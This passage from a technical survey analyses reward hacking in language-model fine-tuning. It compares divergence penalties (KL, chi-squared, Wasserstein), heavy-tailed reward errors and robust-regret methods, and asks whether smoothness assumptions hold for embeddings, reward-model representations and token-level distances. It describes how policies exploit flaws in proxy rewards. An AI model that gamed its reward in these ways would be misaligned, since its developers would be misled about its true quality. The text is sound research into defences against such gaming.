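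The correlation is also easier to estimate than a Lipschitz constant. It depends on averages over ordinary responses, so a developer with some access to the true reward can estimate it from a sample. If the sample missed a one-in-a-million spike of this size, the estimate would barely change, but that spike could determine the Lipschitz constant L.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five environments, including language-model training with a larger reward model as the true reward. In environments with many steps, they compared both the policies' action choices and the share of time each policy spends in each situation. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, for the best version and weight of each penalty.

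| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic mitigation | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

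Either penalty prevents the collapse that occurs without one. Chi-squared does better than KL in four of the five environments, but on the language model its lead of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27). Choosing the best penalty weight also requires the true reward.

Other researchers have taken up the approach. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same correlation assumption, and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) cites evidence that a mixed chi-squared penalty reduces overoptimisation more than KL does.

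Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, disagree. They judge a policy by its win rate, the share of comparisons with the reference policy's responses that it wins. On this measure, they prove, best-of-n with a chi-squared penalty can do arbitrarily worse than best-of-n with a penalty of their own, based on

Σ max(0, π(y) − M · π0(y)).

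This counts only the part of each response's probability that exceeds M times its reference value. The relaxed Wasserstein distance of Gleave and colleagues reduces to the same quantity when any two different responses are at distance 1. Sriraman and Block assume bounded rewards and a proxy that orders most pairs of typical responses correctly, but not smoothness.

### The cost of harmless changes

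Measures based on probability alone treat a shift to a harmless paraphrase the same as an equally large shift to something harmful. Suppose every answer has two versions, one with "I will" and one with "I'll", that lie 0.05 apart and have the same reward error. The reference policy uses the contraction 1% of the time, whatever the content, and training raises this to 99% without changing the average error. Across different contents, let the error have a range of 10, a standard deviation of 1 and a Lipschitz constant of 5. The table compares the resulting bounds with those for the spike.

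| | Spike | Contractions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rise in average error | 2.0 | 0 |
| Wasserstein bound | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Total variation bound | 2.0 | 9.8 |
| KL bound, using Pinsker | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| Chi-squared bound | 2.0 | 9.8 |

The Wasserstein bound is much tighter for contractions because probability moves a distance of only 0.05, while R / L is 2. But a single pair of responses with a slope of 200 between them raises the Wasserstein bound to 9.8 as well, even if training never changes the probability of either response.

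Chi-squared also grows very quickly with the length of a response. If training changes the distribution of each of 100 independent tokens by a chi-squared divergence of 0.1, the divergence for the whole response is 1.1^100 − 1, or nearly 14,000. The bound then allows the average error to rise by 117 standard deviations. KL adds up across tokens, so for the same change it is at most 9.5 nats.

### Errors with heavy tails

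The Pinsker bound needs a bounded error, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that without one, a small KL divergence may not keep the error small. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, nearly all of that gain in proxy reward is error.

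The construction raises the total probability of responses with a proxy reward above t to c/t. This raises the average by at least about c, while the KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log(1/p), where p is the original probability of those responses. If p = 1/t³ and c = 5, the KL divergence is about 0.07 at t = 1,000 and about 0.00014 at t = 1,000,000, but the average rises by about 5 in both cases. With the light tail p = e^(−t), the construction fails because the KL divergence approaches 5 instead of zero.

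Chi-squared still works in this example. It is about 25,000 at t = 1,000 and keeps growing, and the chi-squared bound holds whenever the error has finite variance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extend this to the Rényi divergences, a family that includes log(1 + χ²). They prove that limiting such a divergence keeps the average reward finite under a class of heavy tails where a KL limit does not. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties also kept proxy and gold rewards in closer agreement than a KL penalty did.

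Kwa and colleagues proved that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Texts of limited length also have bounded rewards, so the practical question is whether rewards look heavy-tailed over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues used the Starling reward model to score 16,000 texts written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and the scores were approximately normal. They then searched for high-scoring token sequences. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 points. A KL penalty would therefore rule out the text they found, at least for this reward model. However, a sample of 16,000 is too small to reveal much about one-in-a-million responses.

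Light tails are not sufficient either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed and unbounded. They also show that this result can fail without independence. Suppose the true reward has a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of true reward, yet selecting for higher and higher proxy scores brings the average true reward back to zero. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

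A bounded proxy would prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but clipping a reward can create new errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a very large one.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, limit the error itself. They compare the best KL-penalised policy for the proxy with the best one for the true reward, under the same penalty. If both rewards are bounded, the difference in true reward is at most

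C · (standard deviation of r*) · √(E_π0[e²]),

where C depends on the strength of the penalty. The dependence can be severe, because the error enters the best policy through the factor exp(e/β). In the spike example, the spike's proxy reward is 6 points above its neighbours'. Its probability under the best KL-penalised policy is 0.0004 at β = 1, 0.14 at β = 0.5 and 0.77 at β = 0.4. This is still much better protection than the Wasserstein penalty gives, since that penalty moves all the probability to the spike at every β below 120.

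Ordinary reward-model training can minimise the Bradley–Terry loss and still leave an arbitrarily large error, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out. They show that averaging n independently trained reward models shrinks the drop in true reward in proportion to 1/√n. This result requires the models to be right on average, because averaging does not remove a bias they all share.

### When no penalty weight works

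Penalising rare behaviour has a further drawback if the best behaviour is also rare under the reference policy. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested this in four small gridworlds in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. In each of ten runs per gridworld, they compared a safe reference policy, a hacking policy trained on the flawed reward, and a good policy trained on the true reward, and checked whether any penalty weight λ would rank the good policy first.

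Let G be a policy's gain in the flawed reward over the reference policy, and D its divergence from it. The good policy beats the reference if G_good > λ · D_good, and it beats the hacking policy if

λ · (D_hack − D_good) > G_hack − G_good.

If hacking earns more and is no further from the reference, no λ can satisfy the second condition. If hacking is further away, λ must be large enough to suppress it and small enough to allow the good policy, and such a λ may not exist.

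Opryshko and colleagues tried two divergences, KL and the square root of chi-squared. A suitable weight existed in every run of one gridworld and in no run of the other three when the policies' action probabilities rose smoothly with the actions' estimated value. When the policies almost always took the action with the highest estimated value, a suitable weight existed in 0% to 60% of runs, depending on the gridworld and the divergence. It never existed in a gridworld where a switch changes the reward for collecting rocks from −1 to +10.

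This is a demanding test, because a penalty can permit real improvement without ranking the best policy first. The result also depends on the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared penalty did well on a tomato-watering task, while Opryshko and colleagues, using a different reference policy, found a suitable weight in at most 30% of runs on their own version of the task. The two conditions apply to any measure of distance, so replacing D with W1 can change which policies count as close but does not remove the problem.

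### Uncertainty about the reward function

Wang, Liu and Blanchet use a Wasserstein distance for another purpose. They leave the policy free to move and consider every reward function that might be the true one. Their distance between two reward functions, for a given prompt, is the sum of the absolute differences between the rewards they give to each response. The method considers every probability distribution over reward functions within a Wasserstein distance δ of the proxy. Wang and colleagues prove that only the average reward function matters, so for each prompt the set reduces to all rewards s with

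Σ |s(y) − r(y)| ≤ δ.

This condition does not use a distance between responses. Two nearly identical texts may have completely different errors, as long as the errors add up to no more than δ.

The method then minimises the worst-case regret, measured against the best policy for whichever s turns out to be true. In the worst case, the whole budget δ goes to a single response y′. The best policy would then always write y′ and earn r(y′) + δ, while the chosen policy earns E_π[r] + δ · π(y′). The worst-case regret is therefore

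δ + max over y′ of (r(y′) − δ · π(y′)) − E_π[r].

To keep this low, the policy gives some probability to responses with proxy rewards close to the highest. In the three-response example, where the proxy rewards are 1, 1.6 and 3, the best policy is (0, 0, 1) for δ = 1, (0, 0.15, 0.85) for δ = 2 and (0.16, 0.28, 0.56) for δ = 5. As δ grows further, the policy approaches equal probabilities for all responses.

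Dropping the smoothness assumption also removes the certificate. Low worst-case regret does not guarantee improvement on the reference policy, as the spike shows. Suppose that many ordinary responses have equal proxy rewards, and that δ is 10, just enough to include the true reward. Always writing the spike has a worst-case regret of 4, while spreading the probability over ordinary responses has a worst-case regret of about 16, because the spike's true reward might be even higher than its proxy reward. The method therefore always writes the spike, and the true reward falls by 4.

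There are too many possible responses to list, so the practical algorithm treats a group of sampled responses as if it were the full set. It adds a bonus to the proxy reward, replaces the maximum in the formula with a smooth approximation, and otherwise trains with GRPO. The budget grows with the policy's KL divergence from the reference because the Donsker–Varadhan inequality allows larger errors at higher KL. Wang and colleagues set the initial budget by comparing proxy and gold scores on a small pilot set.

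They tested the method in the same experiment as PPO and GRPO, with five runs each. The table gives the peak gain in held-out reward and the proxy gain at that point.

| Method | Peak held-out gain | Proxy gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, smooth bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus for one sampled response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
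| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The last row comes from a more familiar robust method, which maximises the lowest reward that any s in the set gives. This amounts to subtracting δ times the probability of the policy's most likely response, so the method spreads probability without regard to the proxy's ranking. Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all responses correctly, minimising regret gives at least as much true reward as this method.

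The full method's lead over GRPO depends on its practical additions, because the version that gives the whole bonus to one sampled response did worse than GRPO. One of those additions, the growing budget, makes the method depend on distance from the reference policy again. The comparison did not include a KL, chi-squared or Wasserstein penalty on the policy, and Wang and colleagues report that all the methods could still deteriorate once the policy drifted too far from its starting point.

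## Which distance between responses makes the assumption plausible

Whether the reward error e changes gradually depends on which responses count as close. Under the Lipschitz condition with L = 1, the errors of two responses can differ by at most the distance between them under the ground metric. The tightest bound would come from the metric d(y, y′) = |e(y) − e(y′)|, because any other metric that satisfies the condition assigns distances at least as large. But computing this metric requires knowing the true reward. Developers have to use distances that they can compute from the texts, and hope that the error still satisfies the condition.

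### Counting changed tokens

The simplest candidate is edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one response into another. A chain of single edits connects any two responses, so their errors differ by at most the number of edits times the largest change in error that a single edit can cause. The Lipschitz constant L therefore equals that largest change.

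That makes L easy to interpret, and it is also easy to show that L can be large. The automated judge that accepted a blank space as an answer to most problems, but almost never accepted a full stop, has an L of at least 1. If the proxy and the true reward both lie between 0 and 1, the error has a range of at most 2, so the bound is uninformative once training changes more than two tokens per response on average.

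Token counts also poorly reflect the differences readers notice. Wu and colleagues used look-alike letters, which a reader would hardly notice but which change many tokens. This metric therefore treats the edited text as distant, and the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about L. Inserting "not" changes only one token but can reverse the meaning of a whole response.

### Sentence embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, and developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If every vector is scaled to length 1, the straight-line distance between two of them is

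√(2(1 − cosine similarity)),

which lies between 0 and 2. Under this distance, paraphrases ought to be close together and contradictions far apart.

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested an embedding model with 80 million parameters on 8,327 short texts. A language model wrote two variants of each text, a rewrite that kept every fact and a near-copy with one fact altered, such as "beryllium" for "magnesium". The embedding model placed the altered copy closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of cases. Mean similarity to the original was 0.9919 for altered copies and 0.8269 for faithful rewrites. Length explains part of the difference, because the rewrites were about five times as long as the originals. Even among the least expanded quarter of rewrites, the altered copies' similarity was 0.12 higher on average.

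Other embedding models also put reversed statements close together. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which inserting "not" into a long sentence about grants left its similarity to the original at 0.98. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a deployed safety check meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. The check flagged none of 56 such rewrites, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug".

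The table shows these similarities converted to distances. The values in the last column apply if the edit lowers the true reward by 1 point and leaves the proxy unchanged.

| Edit | Cosine similarity | Straight-line distance | L is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact altered, mean (Adeola) | 0.9919 | 0.13 | 7.9 |
| "Not" inserted (*Concept Fields*) | 0.98 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| "Withhold" to "administer" (Frias) | 0.9608 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
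| Meaning-breaking edit with the highest similarity (Frias) | 0.9997 | 0.024 | 41 |

An L of 7.9 is already too large to be useful. If training teaches a policy to replace each answer with a longer, faithful rewrite at the typical distance of 0.59, the bound allows the average error to rise by 7.9 × 0.59 ≈ 4.7 points. But the error lies between −1 and 1, so it can't rise by more than 2.

Embeddings contain some information about negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested whether embeddings place a sentence closer to one with a similar meaning than to its own negation. They did so in 77% of cases when people had rated the two sentences as nearly equivalent, but in only 48% when people had rated them as roughly equivalent. Frias found that much of the difficulty in telling reversals from paraphrases comes from wording, since people usually reverse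 an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it by changing nearly all of them. With word overlap held equal, the two best of nine embedding configurations ranked a paraphrase as closer to the original than a reversal 79% to 90% of the time.

That comparison is the fair way to judge what an embedding model has learned. It does not make the Lipschitz assumption plausible, because a policy can make the one-word edit, and the Lipschitz constant L depends on how far that edit moves the vector.

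Numbers are even harder for embedding models. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question in 54% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was highest, at 62%, for decimals such as 0.8, and no better than guessing for four-digit numbers. The test measures each answer's distance from the question, not the distance between answers, so it gives no slope. But it suggests that distance in these spaces has little to do with whether a number is right. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) likewise found that embeddings grouped statements about a heat engine more by surface features than by correct physics.

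Retraining the embedding model helps. After Adeola trained it to rank faithful rewrites above altered copies, the mean similarities were 0.9823 for rewrites and 0.9495 for altered copies. If these averages held for every text, the bound for the rewriting policy would fall from 4.6 to about 0.6, but L depends on the worst pair, and the altered copy was still closer in about 70% of cases. The new embeddings also captured other distinctions less well. A classifier using them to tell whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither was right 53% of the time, down from 71% before retraining.

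### The reward model's own representation

A developer can avoid general-purpose embeddings and measure distance inside the reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe the usual design, in which the network turns a prompt and response into a vector h and the score is a weighted sum of its entries, r = ⟨u, h⟩. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

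|r(y) − r(y′)| ≤ ‖u‖ · ‖h(y) − h(y′)‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The proxy is therefore Lipschitz by construction, with a constant of at most ‖u‖. Some reward models have a more complex final stage. The one in *You Only Judge Once* (2026) is a small two-layer network, but its slope also has a finite limit, which anyone can compute from its weights.

Under this metric, a response that scores 6 points above another on the proxy must lie at least 6/‖u‖ away from it. A gap that large at a distance of 0.05 would require ‖u‖ to be at least 120. If a small edit to the text changes the score sharply, the two versions are far apart under this metric, because the edit moves h a long way.

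The metric also depends less on exact wording than a token count does. Razin and colleagues trained reward models on a few hand-written replies that agreed or disagreed with a statement, then tested them on paraphrases. Models of the usual design ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. Implicit reward models, which score a response by how much more probable training has made it, ranked about 2% correctly. The task was very simple, and with ordinary preference data, models of the usual design lost some accuracy on paraphrases.

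None of this limits how fast the true reward changes. Take two responses with the same proxy score. Any difference between their true rewards is then a difference in error, so a useful penalty, which needs Lip(e) < Lip(r), can exist only if

|r*(y) − r*(y′)| < ‖u‖ · ‖h(y) − h(y′)‖

for every such pair with different true rewards. In other words, the true reward must change slowly in exactly those directions that the proxy ignores. Reward-model training gives little reason to expect this. It adjusts h to predict people's choices, and if it has missed the difference between a right answer and a wrong one, h may hardly differ between them.

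### Jumps in the true reward

The difficulty is not peculiar to one metric. For any two responses,

|e(y) − e(y′)| ≥ |r*(y) − r*(y′)| − |r(y) − r(y′)|.

If the true reward drops by 1 between two responses that lie 0.1 apart, and the proxy has a slope of at most 2, then the proxy changes by at most 0.2 between them. The error therefore changes by at least 0.8, so its slope is at least 8. Making the proxy smoother raises this lower bound.

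Such jumps are easy to produce. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tests automated judges of mathematics by replacing the correct final answer with a near miss, for example by changing one digit or swapping two, while leaving the reasoning unchanged. In another version, the wrong number also replaces the right one throughout the solution, so the text stays self-consistent.

Tests of reward models that score reasoning step by step show how a smooth proxy can have a steep error. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), rephrasing a solution changed the scores of two such models by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. But when the researchers corrupted the reasoning, many solutions kept high scores. One model's scores fell by the full 1 point for some corrupted solutions and hardly at all for others. The error may have changed little where the score fell, because that offset the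 fall in the true reward, but where the score hardly moved, almost all of the fall in the true reward became error.

Reward models do detect some numerical mistakes. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that altering the numbers in a question so that they no longer matched the solution changed scores more than deleting part of the question did. This suggests that reward models detect a wrong number more easily when it conflicts with other numbers in the text, so they may be more likely to miss a mistake that an answer repeats consistently.

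The assumption is more plausible for some tasks than for others. A wrong year in a long essay may lower its quality only slightly, while a wrong digit in a dose or a mathematical answer can make the response worthless. For graded qualities such as tone or clarity, there is no obvious reason for the true reward to change sharply between similar responses.

A penalised policy moves to the worse response only if the proxy rises, but a very small rise is enough when the distance is also very small. Suppose the wrong version of an answer lies 0.01 from the right one and scores 0.02 higher on the proxy. The proxy's slope is 2, so for any β below 2, moving to the wrong answer raises the penalised objective, even though true reward falls by a full point.

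For tasks with a definite answer, a developer could add 1 to the distance whenever two responses give different final answers. The sum is still a metric, and computing it does not require knowing which answer is right. Changing one digit of the final answer then moves a response by at least 1. However, correcting a wrong answer moves a response as far as spoiling a right one, so a single false acceptance can again leave little or no room for a useful penalty.

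### Why 1 − cosine is not a metric

Developers often use 1 minus the cosine similarity as a distance, as Jinnai and colleagues did for best-of-n sampling. This measure violates the triangle inequality. For vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, the distance from the first to the last is 1, but the two steps through the middle vector are 0.293 each, or 0.586 in total.

This has a drastic effect on the Lipschitz condition. For a small angle θ (in radians), 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, so halving a step divides its cost by four. Suppose that responses filled an arc of angle θ without gaps, and that |f(y) − f(y′)| ≤ L(1 − cosine similarity) for every pair. Divide the arc into n equal steps. The change in f from one end to the other is at most

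n · L · (θ/n)² / 2 = Lθ² / (2n),

which tends to zero as n grows. Hence f is the same at both ends. The same argument works on any region where small steps can connect every pair of points, so only constant functions satisfy the condition there. A reward error that varies at all would violate it for every finite L.

Real texts form a finite set, so the steps cannot become arbitrarily small. Let c = 1 − cosine similarity be the cost, and let ĉ(y, y′) be the lowest total cost of any chain of responses from y to y′. If an error satisfies the Lipschitz condition for c, adding up its changes along the lowest-cost chain shows that it also satisfies the condition for ĉ. The converse holds because ĉ is never larger than c, so the two conditions are equivalent. ĉ is the largest function that obeys the triangle inequality and never exceeds c, which makes it the largest metric below c, provided that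 different texts have different embeddings.

The strength of the assumption thus depends on which other responses are available. With nine responses evenly spaced between two at right angles, ĉ is 0.123, and with 99 it is 0.012. The direct cost is 1 in both cases. Jinnai and colleagues sampled 128 responses per prompt, and chains can pass only through those samples, so the condition is weaker than it would be over all texts.

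The straight-line distance and the angle between the vectors are both metrics, so they avoid the problem. Zhu and colleagues reserve the name "Wasserstein distance" for costs that are a true metric raised to a power. Since 1 − cosine similarity is half the square of the straight-line distance, by that rule it belongs to W2, whereas the duality with Lipschitz functions applies to W1. The choice of distance also changes the L required. For Adeola's altered facts, an error change of 1 point requires an L of 7.9 under the straight-line distance but 123 under 1 − cosine similarity.

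On the summarisation task, Na and colleagues replaced straight-line distance between tokens with cosine distance, which is not a metric. The win rate against KL training rose from 0.608 to 0.644, a change within the reported spread, so the success of their penalty apparently did not depend on the cost being a metric.

Chains also limit the more promising idea of having a language model compare two responses directly. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) tested sentence pairs that share almost all their words, only some of which are paraphrases. Cosine similarity was near chance at identifying the paraphrases, while Qwen models that read both sentences together ranked a paraphrase above a non-paraphrase 92% to 99% of the time. A developer could use such judgments as a measure of distance. But if the model rates each step in a long series of small edits as almost no change, the distances along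 the chain add up to a small total even when its two ends contradict each other.

### Adding up distances between next tokens

Na and colleagues base their penalty on the sum of next-token Wasserstein distances. This sum also bounds the change in average error, but under a different smoothness assumption.

For a partial response s, let V(s) be the average error of the finished response if the *reference* policy writes the rest. At the start, V is E_π0[e]. For a finished response it is e(y). Write s_n for the first n − 1 tokens of a response y, and s_n a for the same text followed by token a. The changes in V from token to token add up to e(y) − E_π0[e]. Averaging over responses that the new policy writes gives

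E_π[e] − E_π0[e] = E_π[Σ_n (V(s_{n+1}) − V(s_n))].

Since V(s_n) is itself the average of V(s_n a) over the reference policy's next token, this equals

E_π[Σ_n Σ_a (π(a | s_n) − π0(a | s_n)) · V(s_n a)].

Reinforcement learning researchers know this as the performance-difference identity. Now suppose that for every prefix s, the values V(sa) and V(sa′) differ by at most L_tok times the distance between tokens a and a′. The easy half of duality applies at each position, and

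|E_π[e] − E_π0[e]| ≤ L_tok · E_π[Σ_n W1(π(· | s_n), π0(· | s_n))].

This proves the bound for the exact distance. Na and colleagues use a smoothed distance, which subtracts the plan's entropy divided by 100. With 258 tokens on each side, this can lower the result by up to 0.11 per token. To keep the bound, a developer can use the plan's transport cost without that term.

The token-level sum can be much smaller than a distance between whole responses. Suppose the first token decides whether a 100-token answer is in English or French, and training moves 0.3 of the probability from English to French but changes nothing else. If any two different tokens are at distance 1, the token-level sum is 0.3, because the policies differ only in how they choose the first token. Counting changed tokens in whole responses gives a distance of about 30. If French answers have an average error 1 point higher,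 an L_tok of 1 gives a bound of 0.3, which equals the actual rise in average error. The bound for whole responses is about 3 even with an L of 0.1.

L_tok has to be large enough to cover all the consequences of choosing one token over another. It must also be large enough for the prefix where that choice matters most, because the distance between two tokens' embeddings is the same after every prefix. For instance, replacing 7 with 8 may do no harm in a list of examples but make a final answer wrong.

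### What averaging over continuations can flatten

V averages over many possible endings, so it can be smoother than the error itself. Suppose a response with an error of 10 ends in three unusual tokens, each with probability 0.01 under the reference policy given the preceding text, and all other endings have an error of zero. V is 0.00001 before the first of these tokens, 0.001 after it, 0.1 after the second and 10 after the third. Averaging keeps V small after the first token, but V reaches the full error after the third because no endings remain to average over.

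Averaging cannot entirely remove a spike in the error. V must rise from E_π0[e] to e(y) over the N tokens of a response, so at least one token raises it by (e(y) − E_π0[e])/N or more. For an error of 10 in a response of 200 tokens, with an average error of zero, that minimum is 0.05. The assumption is far more useful if the rise is spread evenly over the response than if it happens at one token.

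How often reference policies finish with a correct answer gives some idea of which case is typical, although it concerns the true reward and not the error. The choice of first token seems to matter little. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin with less probable tokens. The twentieth most probable first token was about a thousand to ten million times less probable than the most probable one, but final accuracy differed by at most 6.3 percentage points.

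Later choices can matter much more. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed solutions to competition problems at ten evenly spaced points and had a small Qwen model finish each truncated solution 16 times. In the examples shown, the success rate was high from early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. Because the cuts were a tenth of a solution apart, the drop could have built up over many tokens. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) isolates single tokens that sharply change the chance of success. It notes that these "pivotal" tokens are often choices that lead the model to a worse approach, rather than mistakes. The alternatives might therefore well be close under a distance based on meaning.

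How much averaging helps also depends on whether the reference policy can recover from a mistake. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), some models corrected an error that researchers had placed in a partial solution and reached the right answer, while others continued from it. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) restarted failed solutions from just before the point of failure and found that some could still succeed while others kept failing. A reference policy that corrects itself makes V flatter in the middle of a response, so L_tok depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

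*Hista and Numca* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that V should be smooth. It bounds how much each part of a transformer layer can magnify a difference, and so links the distance between two partial responses' internal states to the chance that they end in the same reward. But these bounds multiply from layer to layer, so if each of 30 layers could double a difference, the total factor would be about a billion. Recovery also depends on more than the content of a step. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that changing the style of a model's reasoning could impair its recovery, so even a faithful paraphrase partway through a response can change V.

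## Whether the worst case matters or only the responses a policy reaches

Under every practical ground metric, some similar responses can have very different errors. The steepest pair, meaning the one with the largest difference in error per unit of distance, sets the Lipschitz constant L, even if no policy ever generates either response. A bound could instead count only the steep pairs that the policy reaches during training. This helps only if steep pairs are rare among ordinary responses and stay rare as training proceeds. The evidence is better for the first condition than for the second.

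### Estimating the constant from samples

The steepest slope in a sample of pairs is a lower bound on L, and the sample size limits how common steeper pairs are likely to be. If a share p of all pairs exceeds a given slope, the chance that n independent random pairs include none of them is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. After sampling 1,000 pairs, a developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of pairs are steeper than the steepest one found. This does not limit how much steeper those pairs can be, and it applies only to pairs drawn in the same way as the sample.

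The most direct measurement for reward models comes from a paper on image generation, *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning*. The researchers used SD-Turbo, a model that turns random noise into an image over a series of steps. At each step, the model's current guess at the finished image is a *latent*, a long list of numbers that a decoder turns into pixels. For each of four reward models, the researchers scaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Then, for every pair of steps in the same run, they divided the change in reward by the distance between the two latents.

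| Reward model | Median slope | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 0.00021 | 0.00098 | 0.00254 |
| ImageReward | 0.00011 | 0.00094 | 0.00246 |
| HPSv2 | 0.00016 | 0.00073 | 0.00248 |
| PickScore | 0.00019 | 0.00087 | 0.00181 |

The paper takes each maximum as an estimate of the Lipschitz constant and concludes that the rewards are smooth. The size of the maxima depends on the unit of distance, so small values alone do not show that the rewards are smooth. A latent for SD-Turbo's standard image size holds 16,384 numbers. If each has a variance of about 1, two unrelated latents are about 180 apart, and a slope of 0.0025 over that distance changes the reward by 0.45, nearly half its range. Ratios between slopes do not depend on the unit, and the steepest pair was 9 to 22 times as steep as the median pair and 2.1 to 3.4 times as steep as the 99th percentile. These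 gaps give no sign that the true Lipschitz constant is just above the largest slope found.

The sample may also be smaller than it looks. Its 156,800 pairs are exactly the number that 128 runs of 50 steps would produce. Pairs from one run all show versions of the same image, so they are not independent. If the sample consists of 128 runs, up to 2.3% of runs could contain a steeper pair.

The paper used the assumption only to estimate rewards at steps between those it had scored, and typical slopes may be enough for that. The measured slopes are not enough for the bound on reward error, because they are slopes of the proxy rather than of the error, and the sample leaves out whatever a model trained against these rewards would produce. The sample also compares stages of one image, whereas a policy can move probability between different images. Text adds a further difficulty because the smallest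 possible change is one token, which can make an answer wrong, whereas a latent can change by an arbitrarily small amount.

*TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) has the closest measurement for text. It studied process reward models, which score a solution after each reasoning step. For 1,000 solutions, the researchers divided the change in score between consecutive steps by a measure of how far the internal state had moved. The average ratio was 0.33 for an ordinary process reward model and 0.27 for one they trained to score more consistently from step to step. They give cosine similarity as the divisor, which is high when two states are close, so the ratio is not a slope unless they subtracted the similarity from 1. Even with a proper distance, an average is weak evidence about L, because one pair in 10,000 with a slope of 200 would raise the average by only 0.02. The ratio also compares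 a text with its continuation rather than with an alternative response.

*Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) tested a different Lipschitz condition. The researchers slightly perturbed a language model's next-token probabilities and found that the log-likelihood of the continuation changed slowly as the total variation distance grew. The reward was this log-likelihood, not a learned judgment of quality. The paper warns that the assumption may fail for other rewards, especially discontinuous ones.

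### Bounding the constant from weights

More sampling can only raise the lower bound. An upper bound has to come from the reward model's weights. A neural network applies a series of layers, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, give the standard result for simple networks, in which weight matrices W_1 to W_K alternate with functions that never magnify differences:

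Lip(f) ≤ ‖W_1‖ · ‖W_2‖ · … · ‖W_K‖,

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the network's true constant, because different layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and divides the second by 10, and the next layer does the reverse. Ignoring the activation functions between them, the two layers cancel out, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 100. With fifteen such pairs, the true constant is still 1, but the product is 10^30. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for simple networks, so no known method is efficient for large ones.

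Language models also contain *self-attention*, which the formula does not cover. At each position in a text, self-attention computes a weighted average of the vectors at all positions. The weights come from dot products between vectors, which the softmax function turns into positive numbers that add up to 1. For softmax alone, the upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant can meet. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the constant is at most 1/2, and sampled slopes reached 0.4999 on the attention scores of GPT-2 and 0.4995 on those of Qwen3. Slopes sampled on the outputs of an image classifier stayed well below 1/2, so even for this simple function, the largest slope found depended on which data the researchers sampled.

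Self-attention as a whole has no finite constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The proof by Kim and colleagues is easiest to follow when each position holds a single number. If the number at one position is 0, all its dot products are 0, so its output is the plain average of all the numbers. Raising that number slightly shifts weight towards the larger numbers. The output then rises at a rate of

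a · (variance of the numbers) + 1/N,

where N is the number of positions and a is a learned weight. If a = 1 and the three numbers are 0, 10 and −10, the rate is 67. If they are 0, 100 and −100, it is 6,667. Spreading the numbers further apart makes the rate as large as one likes.

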